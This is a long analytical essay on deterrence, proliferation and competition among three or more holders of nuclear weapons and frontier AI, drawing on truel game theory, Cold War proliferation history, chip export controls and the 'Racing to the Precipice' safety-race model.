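In this example, the United States could deter both Russia and China with half as many weapons as their combined 3,100. But a third power does make deterrence harder, because the share of its weapons that has to survive rises from 6% to 29%. A state can meet that requirement by making its weapons harder to destroy, for instance by keeping more of them on submarines at sea, which threatens its rivals less than building more missiles would. The table also shows that much of the disagreement is about how much damage counts as unacceptable. Someone who thinks deterrence requires McNamara's 400 weapons will find the third power far more worrying than someone who thinks 100 is enough.

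Lieber and Press's answer fails if the United States uses its weapons for counterforce, meaning it aims them at the enemy's weapons and other military targets. American policy rules out deliberately targeting civilians, so every new Chinese missile silo becomes another target. If 350 new Chinese missiles need two warheads each, the United States needs 700 more warheads that would survive an attack. If all three powers aimed one warhead at each enemy warhead, each would need as many warheads as the other two combined, which the parity proof shows is impossible.

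Missiles with many warheads could let each of three equal powers target all of its rivals' missiles, but this would be dangerous. If each missile carries ten warheads and two are enough to destroy it in its silo, a state needs only a fifth as many warheads as its rivals have between them. Each power could then disarm both of the others by firing first, so all three would have a strong reason to do so.

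Lieber and Press would therefore keep counterforce for weaker enemies such as North Korea and threaten cities only in response to the most extreme attacks. Acton would stop targeting nuclear forces altogether and target conventional forces and war industry instead. Greg Weaver, by contrast, concludes in *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Weaver and Woolf 2024) that the United States may need more deployed weapons to deter both rivals at once.

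A joint attack would also weaken the argument, though Lieber and Press think one extremely unlikely. Two governments would have to share their most sensitive plans and trust each other with their survival. The more realistic danger is that *s* falls for everyone. Lieber and Press believe that accurate missiles and better sensors are making all nuclear forces easier to destroy. Acton doubts that the effect is large enough to matter, because mobile missiles can move between tunnels and bridges when no satellite is overhead, and silo missiles can launch before an attack lands.

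AI could help a state find an enemy's mobile missiles, but it could also help the enemy hide them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies can create reasons to strike first, but adds that rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance.

### The three-way duel

Game theorists study contests among three enemies through a puzzle called the truel, a three-person duel. A hits his target one time in three, B two times in three, and C every time. They take turns firing in that order until only one is alive. Each may fire at either opponent or miss on purpose.

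To find A's best first move, we first need his chance of winning, *x*, when only A and B are left and A fires first. He wins at once with probability 1/3. Otherwise he needs B to miss, which also has probability 1/3, and his chance of winning is then *x* again. So *x* = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)*x*, which gives *x* = 3/7.

Now suppose A begins by missing on purpose. B fires at C, because C would otherwise kill him.

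- If B hits, with probability 2/3, A gets the first shot against B and wins with probability 3/7.
- If B misses, with probability 1/3, C kills B. A then has one shot at C, which hits with probability 1/3, and dies if it misses.

| | How he survives | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, the worst shot | (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) | 25/63, about 40% |
| B | 2/3 × 4/7 | 8/21, about 38% |
| C, the perfect shot | 1/3 × 2/3 | 2/9, about 22% |

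The best marksman is the least likely to survive. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, also calculate A's chances of survival under his other options. If he starts by firing at C, his chance falls to 59/189, or 31%, because a hit would give B the first shot in the duel that follows. If he starts by firing at B, it falls to 50/189, or 26%, because a hit would leave him facing C, who never misses.

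The truel, a puzzle about a duel between three people, suggests that the strongest of three rivals becomes the others' main target, and that the weakest does well to let the other two fight. The weakest benefits from whatever the middle rival does to the strongest, even though the two have made no agreement. Martin Shubik, the economist who coined the word "truel", thought that a weaker country could gain in the same way from a conflict between two stronger ones.

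But the result depends heavily on the rules. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, describes a version in which chance decides who fires next. There, the weakest player should also fire at the strongest. With hit rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, the survival chances are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the strongest still does worst. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* finds that the strongest has the best chance in some contests where the two stronger players fire before the weakest, because those two can tacitly cooperate by holding their fire until the weakest has to shoot at someone.

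*Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises the work of Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, who found that pacts in truels are fragile and that players are more careful when nobody knows which round will be the last, because nobody can plan to take the final shot. If all three players are perfect shots with unlimited bullets, nobody wants to fire, since whoever kills one opponent becomes the other's target.

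The truel is a seriously flawed guide to nuclear strategy because a dead player can't shoot back, whereas a state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after an attack. If C could fire once more after being hit, B would gain nothing by hitting him. The puzzle is therefore a much better description of rivals whose forces would not survive an attack than of the nuclear powers of 2026. Unlike the players, states also don't need to be the only survivor, and they can win allies by promising not to attack them.

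For AI, the order of fire matters most. If C fires first in the original puzzle, he kills B, A gets one shot at him, and C's chance of survival rises from 22% to 67%. The developer with the best AI might likewise be the first able to use it against the others. If its rivals can act before then, leading is more dangerous than being a close second. Unlike a hit in the puzzle, a cyberattack or a theft of weights would rarely eliminate a rival. The victim would repair the damage and, if it could identify the attacker, remember who it was.

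### Wars that a third party starts

A weak player who gains when the other two fight may want to start the fight. Catherine the Great told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into war with France so that she would be free to act. Nuclear strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two nuclear powers that a third party's actions provoke. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* explains that the main Cold War worry was that a small or new nuclear power would do this deliberately.

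The opportunities for one holder to set two others against each other grow faster than the number of pairs. Each pair among *n* holders has *n* − 2 others that might do this, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 possible cases. There are none with two holders, three with three and 252 with nine.

The third party does not have to be a state or have weapons. In 2016 a website called AWD News published a false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and the Israeli defence ministry then pointed out that the story was false. Two holders can therefore have this problem even without a third, although another holder can fake an attack far more convincingly than a website can.

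Evidence about who launched an attack is weaker when someone may have planted it. Suppose A is attacked and initially thinks there is a 60% chance that B did it and a 40% chance that C did. A then finds evidence against B that would turn up 80% of the time if B were guilty, and 50% of the time if C were guilty and trying to frame B. The chance that B did it rises only to 71%. If C could plant the evidence every time, finding it should make A slightly less sure that B did it, lowering the chance from 60% to 55%.

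*Counterattack or Delay* (Hermann, Hermann and Cantor, 1974) examined the records of a series of simulations in which a nation received warning of an imminent strategic attack from an unidentified source and could counterattack or delay its retaliation. Seven variables appeared to be important in the choice, including whether the nation had a system to help its weapons survive, how strong its economy and forces were, and how much tension and ambiguity its leaders perceived.

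It makes sense that the survival of weapons would matter, because a catalytic attack succeeds only if the victim retaliates before finding out who is responsible. A government that expects its weapons to survive can wait and investigate, instead of having to use them before they are lost. Like other simulations, though, the study is better evidence about which considerations matter than about how often real leaders would wait.

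AI makes it easier both to provoke a war and to start one by mistake. Anyone can use a model to mass-produce false reports, recordings and documents, and a state can attack using a downloaded model made by a rival's companies. According to an article in War on the Rocks, faster decisions, less human involvement and disinformation open new routes to unintended nuclear escalation, including catalytic escalation, in which a third party draws two others into conflict. Governments can limit how fast they make these decisions. A country that lets software retaliate automatically against a cyberattack loses time it could use to detect a forgery. Backups of its models and data would let it leave that decision to people.

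### Who could be the third holder of frontier AI?

Russia, the third great nuclear power, has none of the fourteen AI developers at or near the frontier, but it has enough nuclear weapons to destroy either of the two states that do, the United States and China. If either country used AI to track missile submarines, Russia would have to worry about its own. A contest between two holders of frontier AI could therefore destabilise relations among three nuclear powers, even if no third state ever trained a leading model.

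France and South Korea have capable developers, and a state like either of them could become the third holder by spending much more. A group of middle-sized countries could also pool their money, as the proposed partnership of bridge powers would. Most of the likely members are American allies that rely on American chips, so the US government might at first see the group as an addition to its own side. The group would become a real third party if it could keep its data centres running without American consent and decided for itself whom to help. It would also need a way to decide quickly in a crisis, or rivals might doubt that it would retaliate.

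A company acting apart from its government might have a better model than any foreign state, and might know things about that model that its own government does not. But police can reach its staff and buildings, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can make a company comply. A company would count as a separate holder for deterrence only if it could keep operating against its government's wishes, for instance from data centres abroad. For now, a company is more likely to matter by starting a dispute that its government has to resolve. If an American laboratory broke into a Chinese competitor's network without telling Washington, Beijing would probably blame the United States.

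The third holder may not stay third for long. Nuclear forces take many years to build, and Lieber and Press worry that alliances can change within a force's lifetime. In AI, the ranking can change within weeks, as when Google went from seventh to third between September and November. States can't plan against a particular third company, but a third country would need chips, electricity and skilled people, and rivals would see it acquiring them.

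### When two could combine against one

Warheads add up simply, but AI capabilities do not. Two holders can combine by pooling compute or by sharing models, with different effects.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States has 50% of the compute available for frontier work, China has 30% and a third holder has 20%. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year. At that rate, increasing compute by a factor of *k* is equivalent to 12 × ln *k* / ln 6 months of progress.

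| Whom the third holder joins | Resulting shares, United States to China | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 to 30 | No change |
| China | 50 to 50 | China gains about 3.4 months |
| The United States | 70 to 30 | The United States gains about 2.3 months |

The third holder's choice moves the gap by nearly six months, close to the whole lag between the two countries. It would have great influence even though it could never win by itself, and both leaders would have a reason to court it or to stop it joining the other. In practice pooling would move the gap by less, because the partners would have to train across distant data centres, perhaps on incompatible chips, and trust each other with their best methods.

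Coalitions in AI could form much faster than nuclear coalitions and be harder to undo, because a partner needs only a copy of the model's weights and keeps that copy if it later changes sides. But sharing can't give the partners a model better than the best one they already have, so two followers that exchange weights are still behind the leader.

Whether such a combination is decisive depends on what the leader fears. If the first developer of superintelligence could dominate everyone else, each holder would want more compute than the other two combined, and the parity proof would apply to chips as it does to warheads. If a holder only needs to be able to retaliate, its rivals' combined compute matters much less. Using a model for an attack takes far fewer chips than training one. A state that needed 5% of its original chips to retaliate could still do so after two attacks that each destroyed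 70% of the chips it had left, because 9% would remain.

### What could serve as a second strike?

Lieber and Press's argument depends on the fact that what a state needs for nuclear retaliation hardly changes, since old warheads can still destroy cities. Retaliation by cyberattack is more like counterforce, because it has to get past the rival's latest defences. A state therefore needs more capability as each rival grows stronger, and if it faces two rivals, it has to keep up with the better defender.

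A holder could make its retaliation more dependable by choosing targets that change slowly. Old industrial equipment is harder to update than a web browser, so a weaker model might remain able to damage power stations or railways for years. The holder might also gain access to a rival's networks in advance, although the rival could find and remove that access without saying so. A conventional missile would be more dependable, because better software inside a data centre does not make the building harder to hit.

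Nuclear weapons remain the most reliable second strike for states that have them, but few people would believe a threat to use them over a stolen model or a sabotaged training run. The possible third holders also differ in how they could retaliate. France could answer a threat to its existence with its own nuclear weapons, while South Korea would need American help and a company could threaten only to withdraw its services or publish what it knows. A third holder without its own means of retaliation would have to rely on one of the other two for protection, and in a serious crisis the protector would expect a say in how the third holder used its AI.

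## Does one new holder lead others to follow?

A state that fears a newly armed rival can ask an ally for protection or build the same weapon. If it builds one, its own neighbours face the same choice. Strategists call this a proliferation cascade. If cascades are common, allowing one new holder is likely to lead to others.

### How a cascade would work

Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, defines a domino effect as a case in which one state's acquisition of nuclear weapons significantly raises the probability that another state will acquire them. The second state may still fail or change its mind. He lists six ways this can happen:

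- A rival feels threatened and wants a weapon of its own.
- Other states want the prestige that the new nuclear state has won.
- Officials, soldiers or scientists elsewhere who already wanted a bomb gain influence at home.
- The new nuclear state passes its technology on.
- Others see that it paid a bearable political price, which weakens the norm against getting weapons.
- Countries of similar wealth and skill realise that they could do it too.

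A nuclear test can set off all six, whereas a secret arsenal leaves others unsure what its owner has.

How much one new nuclear state matters depends on how many others follow it. Let *R* be the average number of further states that each new nuclear state leads to get weapons. If *R* is below 1, one new nuclear state eventually becomes 1/(1 − *R*) on average, counting the first. That is 1.25 states if *R* is 0.2, two if it is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the spread stops only when no capable and willing states are left. Nobody can measure *R* precisely, but a government that thinks it is 0.2 can let a friendly state get the bomb and expect little further spread, while one that thinks it is 0.9 has to oppose even its friends getting it.

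### What China's test set off

American policy before 1964 was closer to the first view. In 1957 President Eisenhower rejected a proposal to threaten France with cuts in military aid over its nuclear programme. In 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested helping India to build a bomb before China did. A June 1963 intelligence estimate concluded that India probably would not start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese test.

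China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The next US intelligence estimate put the chance that India would seek nuclear weapons at better than even. President Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to reconsider US policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought it might be desirable in some situations for Japan or India to have nuclear weapons, and suggested a stockpile of American weapons that Asian allies could draw on. Gilpatric asked how Washington could judge each case separately when each had so much effect on the others.

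His committee sided with him in January 1965. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* argues that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably start a "chain reaction" in countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, after which Germany and other European countries could not be expected to hold back. The committee recommended a worldwide treaty, tighter limits on sharing weapons technology, and economic restrictions that the president could impose quickly on any state that decided to build a bomb. To reduce demand for nuclear weapons, it also proposed giving Japan a firmer defence commitment and helping India with scientific projects that could bring it prestige. The United States would also support a larger role for India in the United Nations and, if India asked, promise to act against a nuclear attack.

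The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would run together. The Soviet Union feared this force would give West Germany access to the bomb. The Johnson administration let the plan lapse and instead offered its allies a group for consulting on nuclear planning. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had tentatively agreed on what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

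*Our War Against Nuclear War* (The Dish, 2014) quotes Miller as saying that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving toward a nuclear arsenal after the Chinese test. Some of them got much further than others.

India went furthest, testing a device in 1974. It had no alliance with the United States, and the Johnson administration had decided in 1966 to do nothing about its nuclear ambitions. Pakistan also built a bomb, as Gilpatric had predicted, but it began its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India and two years before the Indian test.

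Japan studied whether to build nuclear weapons but did not build them. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Eisaku Sato got President Johnson to privately reaffirm the American nuclear guarantee in January 1965. Sato said he could not report this publicly because so many Japanese were hostile to nuclear weapons. In 1967 he declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto its territory. Official studies in 1968 and 1970 concluded that the drawbacks of a Japanese bomb would outweigh its benefits. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

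The US security guarantee surely helped keep Japan from building nuclear weapons, but Japan had other reasons not to build them. By early 1955 about 32 million people, more than a third of the population, had signed a petition to ban nuclear weapons. Japan may never have had a weapons programme, so it is hard to credit the United States with stopping one.

Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, CIA analysts directly linked China's test to Taiwan's decision to found the institute that housed its weapons work. In 1967 the defence ministry planned to produce plutonium. The physicist Ta-you Wu persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek not to pursue the plan, and the Institute for Science and International Security reports that some in the military later called Wu a traitor for this. Research that could be used for weapons still continued.

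The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* shows that American officials secretly confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan agreed in April 1977 to shut its research reactor, but the next year American inspectors found signs of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that few other countries would tolerate such treatment. He had little choice, because Taiwan depended on American security guarantees and arms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes. The work continued, however. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer on the programme and a CIA informant, defected to the United States. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* recounts how Chang's information led Washington to force the programme to close.

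Australia's interest in nuclear weapons began before China's test. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh, 1997) found that in 1956 Australia's Defence Committee recommended asking Britain for small nuclear weapons. In 1961 Prime Minister Robert Menzies asked Britain to recognise Australia's right to a nuclear capability if important countries in the region acquired one. China's test met that condition, and a year later the cabinet ordered a study of the nuclear option that included the cost of an Australian bomb. In 1966 ministers agreed to international inspections of the country's reactors only after defence officials assured them that the inspections would not directly affect a weapons programme.

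Besides China's test, the Lowy Institute cites Britain's withdrawal from Asia and America's defeat in Vietnam, which made Australians fear that their allies would abandon them. Australia signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 but ratified it only in 1973, after a change of government, according to the National Archives of Australia. Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, attributes this to national identity, while Miller attributes it to American pressure. The change of government seems the simpler explanation for the timing, though the United States had helped to write the treaty.

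| | Did China's test create the interest? | Did American policy end it? |
|---|---|---|
| India | Largely | No |
| Japan | It prompted studies and a request for protection | It helped, but public opinion was already hostile |
| Taiwan | Largely | Yes, after about two decades |
| Australia | It revived an older interest | Doubtful |

### Did the dominoes stand by themselves?

Sceptics point out that few states have followed another in building nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sell Your Dominoes Someplace Else, We're All Stocked Up Here* (2010) quotes the analyst Johan Bergenas, who noted that Israel's bomb set off no chain reaction in the region, even though Israel had rivals on every side. Around the turn of the century, many observers expected a North Korean bomb to lead Japan, South Korea and probably Taiwan to build their own. North Korea tested one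 in 2006, and twenty years later none of the three has built one.

Miller accepts that only India built an arsenal in response to China's test. But he argues that reactive proliferation was common, and that more states would have built arsenals if the United States had not seen the danger and worked to stop them. He also argues that Israel's neighbours could avoid responding to its arsenal because Israel never openly tested a weapon.

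American sanctions are central to Miller's argument in *Stopping the Bomb*. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed laws that committed the government to punish states that took certain steps toward a bomb. Sanctions against programmes already under way worked in only three of 22 cases. In a roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss why this figure is misleading. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares sanctions to speeding fines, which work mainly by deterring people from speeding in the first place.

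In a hypothetical case, 20 states want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them from starting. The United States imposes sanctions on the other five, and one gives up. Sanctions appear to work 20% of the time, although they have stopped 16 of the 20 states. Nobody can observe whether the threat deterred the 15. If those states never wanted a bomb, the record would look the same, but sanctions would have stopped only one state.

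Andrew Coe, another reviewer, uses the success Miller describes as evidence against Miller's argument. If the United States could stop most states from getting the bomb after six others already had it, Coe argues, domino effects must be fairly small, and the United States could perhaps have let some friends go nuclear without losing control. Coe thinks it could not do so because the Soviet Union would have responded by arming its own friends. Both superpowers would then have lost influence over their allies and gained little against each other, so in his view they cooperated to stop other states from getting the bomb. Miller replies that the documents point to fear of what would follow China's test.

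Both sides expect few nuclear states, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. Comparing states by how vulnerable they were to US sanctions would give better evidence. If Miller is right, the vulnerable states should have lost interest in nuclear weapons after the sanctions laws of the late 1970s, and the others should not. This is roughly what happened. Since then, several states have started weapons programmes, but none of them was firmly aligned with the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone does not explain the pattern, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when it was already in force.

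Archives could show more directly why governments stopped their nuclear programs. Julia Macdonald observes in the roundtable that Miller mostly infers their reasons from their actions. Taiwan's files, for instance, might show whether its leaders doubted the American threats or believed them and hoped to hide the work. Cases where Washington relaxed its pressure would also help. Washington eased pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and Pakistan went on to get the bomb, though it was so determined that it might have done so anyway.

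On this evidence, Miller is probably right about Taiwan and South Korea, and the sceptics about most of the states that never began. For a typical new nuclear state, *R* seems to have been well below 1, partly because of American policy.

### Doubts about guarantees in 2026

If security guarantees kept states from following others in getting nuclear weapons, then doubts about those guarantees should make more states want them. Japan is now a test of this. Albessard describes China's growing arsenal, North Korea's consolidation as a nuclear power, and doubts about American promises since Donald Trump returned to office. In December 2025 the press reported that an adviser to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi favoured Japanese nuclear weapons. Some American strategists have also begun to argue that certain allies should have them.

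So far Japan has mostly asked for a stronger guarantee. Debate is growing over whether to let American nuclear weapons into the country, share control of them, or build nuclear-powered submarines. In 2023, 85% of Japanese people wanted to keep American nuclear protection and 67% supported efforts toward nuclear disarmament, so many must have wanted both. Albessard also stresses that the years of building a bomb would be dangerous, because China, North Korea or Russia would find out and Japan would face their reaction before it had anything to deter them with.

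The war in Iran has made that danger easier to picture. Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had highly enriched uranium but no bomb. One lesson is that a state in Iran's position should have finished its weapon, as North Korea did. Iran had accepted limits on its programme in 2015, but the United States withdrew from the agreement three years later. The opposite lesson is that coming close to a bomb invites an attack before the bomb is finished. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025. Saudi Arabia, long seen as a likely candidate to seek a bomb next, signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan that September. A threatened state may still prefer a protector to a bomb of its own if it can find one.

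### How frontier AI spreads

Most of Miller's six mechanisms have a counterpart in AI. Governments fear a rival's models and want the prestige of having their own, and a foreign laboratory's success helps officials who want money for AI at home. The Gilpatric Committee worried that China's test had made the bomb look feasible "even with modest industrial resources". Kimi K3's success despite American chip controls similarly made frontier AI look more feasible.

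The largest difference is in supply, because AI capability moves through at least four channels.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A complete model | The developer or its government, but only before release |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | The developer, if it can spot the customer |
| Theft of weights | A complete model, possibly one the developer never released | The developer's security staff |
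| Movement of staff | Methods for building the next model | Employers and courts, to a limited extent |

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) would cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens. The developer's model learns only what the stronger model's answers contain, and the developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. Distillation alone therefore rarely turns a party with neither into a holder, but it can bring an existing developer closer to the frontier.

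A thief who copies a model's file gets the whole model. A file the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed it takes 26 days, so a laboratory can make theft much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the building.

People are harder to contain than files. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his knowledge was as valuable as the designs. An AI researcher who changes employers can pass on which methods work and which expensive experiments failed without taking any documents. The researcher can also help build the next model, whereas a stolen model falls behind the frontier within months.

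### How much of China's progress is copying?

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have an interest in how distillation's role is judged, and none of their statements separates its effect from that of chips, talent or independent research.

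Kimi K3 was much further behind the best American models at hacking than in general ability, which is a weak clue that it learned from American models. Their developers try to stop customers from getting help with hacking, so there is less to copy. But the gap would make equal sense if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking.

A crackdown would provide a better test. If American developers blocked most distillation and the lag then grew from four months to nine while chip supplies stayed the same, that would suggest distillation is very important. But the US government is tightening chip controls at the same time, which would make it hard to separate the two effects. For now, it seems likely that distillation shortens the lag, but it probably doesn't explain most of what Chinese laboratories can do, because copying answers does not by itself teach a company to train a model as large as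 Moonshot's.

### Chip controls and terms of use

Export controls on chips are the main obstacle slowing new holders. Until recently a Chinese laboratory could avoid them by renting American chips in a data centre abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

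Less frequent releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. A developer whose models are four months behind the frontier when they come out is ten months behind just before its next release if it releases every six months, and sixteen months behind if it releases every twelve.

Chip controls do little to limit the use of models that are already public, because running a copy takes few chips. They also work only while suppliers cooperate. Before 1980, European companies sold sensitive nuclear technology to Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq and others over American objections. Miller finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer after that, and credits the change to American pressure and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules.

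Terms of use are a much weaker restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. They can close the account of a customer who breaks this rule, but the customer can open others under different names. An American company also has little hope of enforcing a contract against a laboratory in Beijing. Stricter identity checks would help, though they would burden ordinary customers somewhat.

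### Whether a middle power should build its own model

A rich country without a leading developer can build a frontier model or rely on an ally's, roughly the choice Japan and Australia faced over nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who writes about AI and middle powers, estimates that building would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, more than all private American investment in AI in 2024 and roughly 2.5% of Germany's annual output. A single training run costs far less, but staying at the frontier requires repeated runs and the data centres, electricity and researchers to support them.

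Whether building is worth this cost depends on how likely the country is to lose access to American models and how much that would cost it. If losing them for good would cost $2 trillion, building makes sense once the chance of that exceeds 25%. But the country could fall back on open-weight models that are a few months behind. If these recovered three-quarters of the value, the loss would shrink to $500 billion, and building would only break even if the cut-off were certain. These figures understate the case for building because they leave out the exports, skills and military uses that a national developer would bring. Still, freely available models, a second-best option that did not exist in the nuclear age, probably reduce the number of states that try to reach the frontier, even as they multiply the number that hold something close to it.

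Relying on an ally's model resembles extended deterrence in that a state gives up a capability because another state promises to provide its benefits. But the two promises fail for different reasons. Allies wonder whether an American president would defend Tokyo with nuclear weapons if doing so might mean losing Los Angeles. American companies make money by supplying AI, so in normal times nobody needs to doubt that they will continue, but Washington can stop the supply at almost no risk to itself, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. An ally that runs its hospitals and ministries on an American model also notices within minutes if it fails, whereas a nuclear guarantee works without anyone using it.

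Cold War allies found partial solutions that a middle power could copy. In 1961 Australia asked to be able to draw on British nuclear weapons in an emergency. The AI equivalent would be a sealed copy of a model's weights, stored in the ally's own data centre, which the ally could open if its supplier cut it off. An American company might well refuse, because the ally would become a holder once it opened the copy. West Germany settled for a say in NATO's nuclear planning instead of shared control of the weapons. A similar arrangement for AI would give allies notice and a chance to make their case before Washington suspended a model.

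### Which nuclear tools exist for AI

| What restrained nuclear spread | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| American guarantees to allies | Commercial access that Washington can suspend |
| A treaty against acquiring weapons | None |
| A credible threat of sanctions | The power to refuse chips, with no agreed list of what would trigger it |
| Rules that rival suppliers share | American chip controls, but no common rule on releasing weights |
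| Inspection of nuclear material | None for weights, and little for training runs |

Some of these tools could work on states that want to train frontier models. Miller's two conditions for effective sanctions are that the threat is credible and that the target depends on the United States. Nearly every middle power depends on American chips and cloud services, so the second condition holds at least as well as it did for Taiwan. The threat is not credible, however, because no law specifies which kinds of AI project would lead the United States to cut off a country's chips. It is also unclear whether the United States would want to stop an ally from building a frontier model. Eisenhower faced the same question over France's nuclear program and decided that the alliance mattered more than stopping it.

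Sanctions and guarantees do little against open weights because they work in the years between a state's decision to seek a nuclear weapon and its success. Taiwan tried for more than two decades and never finished, which gave American officials time to find out and apply pressure. Downloading a model leaves no time for that. Governments also don't need a rival's example to make the download worthwhile, so stopping one government would not keep others from downloading the model.

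Any control would therefore have to apply to the few developers that release strong models, most of them Chinese. In Coe's account, the superpowers cooperated against nuclear spread because arming their friends would have reduced the influence of both. China's incentives over open models look different, because foreign companies that build on Moonshot's or Alibaba's models give China influence, while restricting those models would leave the market to American firms. Beijing would have more reason to agree to a common rule if a model that could help criminals or hostile governments attack China were about to become free to download.

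## Do more competing developers mean less care over safety?

Developers compete to finish the next model as well as to sell the current one. A developer with many rivals may skip safety work to keep up, so a new entrant could make an accident more likely without threatening anybody. Most mathematical models of AI races support this worry, but some suggest the opposite. The two groups differ mainly in their assumptions about who suffers when a developer skips safety work.

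### The original race model

The standard version of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

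A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much teams differ in skill. When *μ* is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

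- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium these are equal, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is below *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise. With *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. The gain from cutting a corner is the same however many teams there are, but a team is exposed to the risk from its own carelessness half the time with two teams and only a fifth of the time with five.

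### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It gains from doing so only if *s* − *Δ* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its expected payoff from losing. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken. With *n* teams, the average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so adding teams narrows the gap and pushes the leader to take more risks.

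These are the risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, nothing | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| *μ* = 1, own capability or everyone's | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| *μ* = 2, nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| *μ* = 2, own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of how close rivals are an information hazard. A team without that knowledge chooses its precautions for an average race, while a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to drop them.

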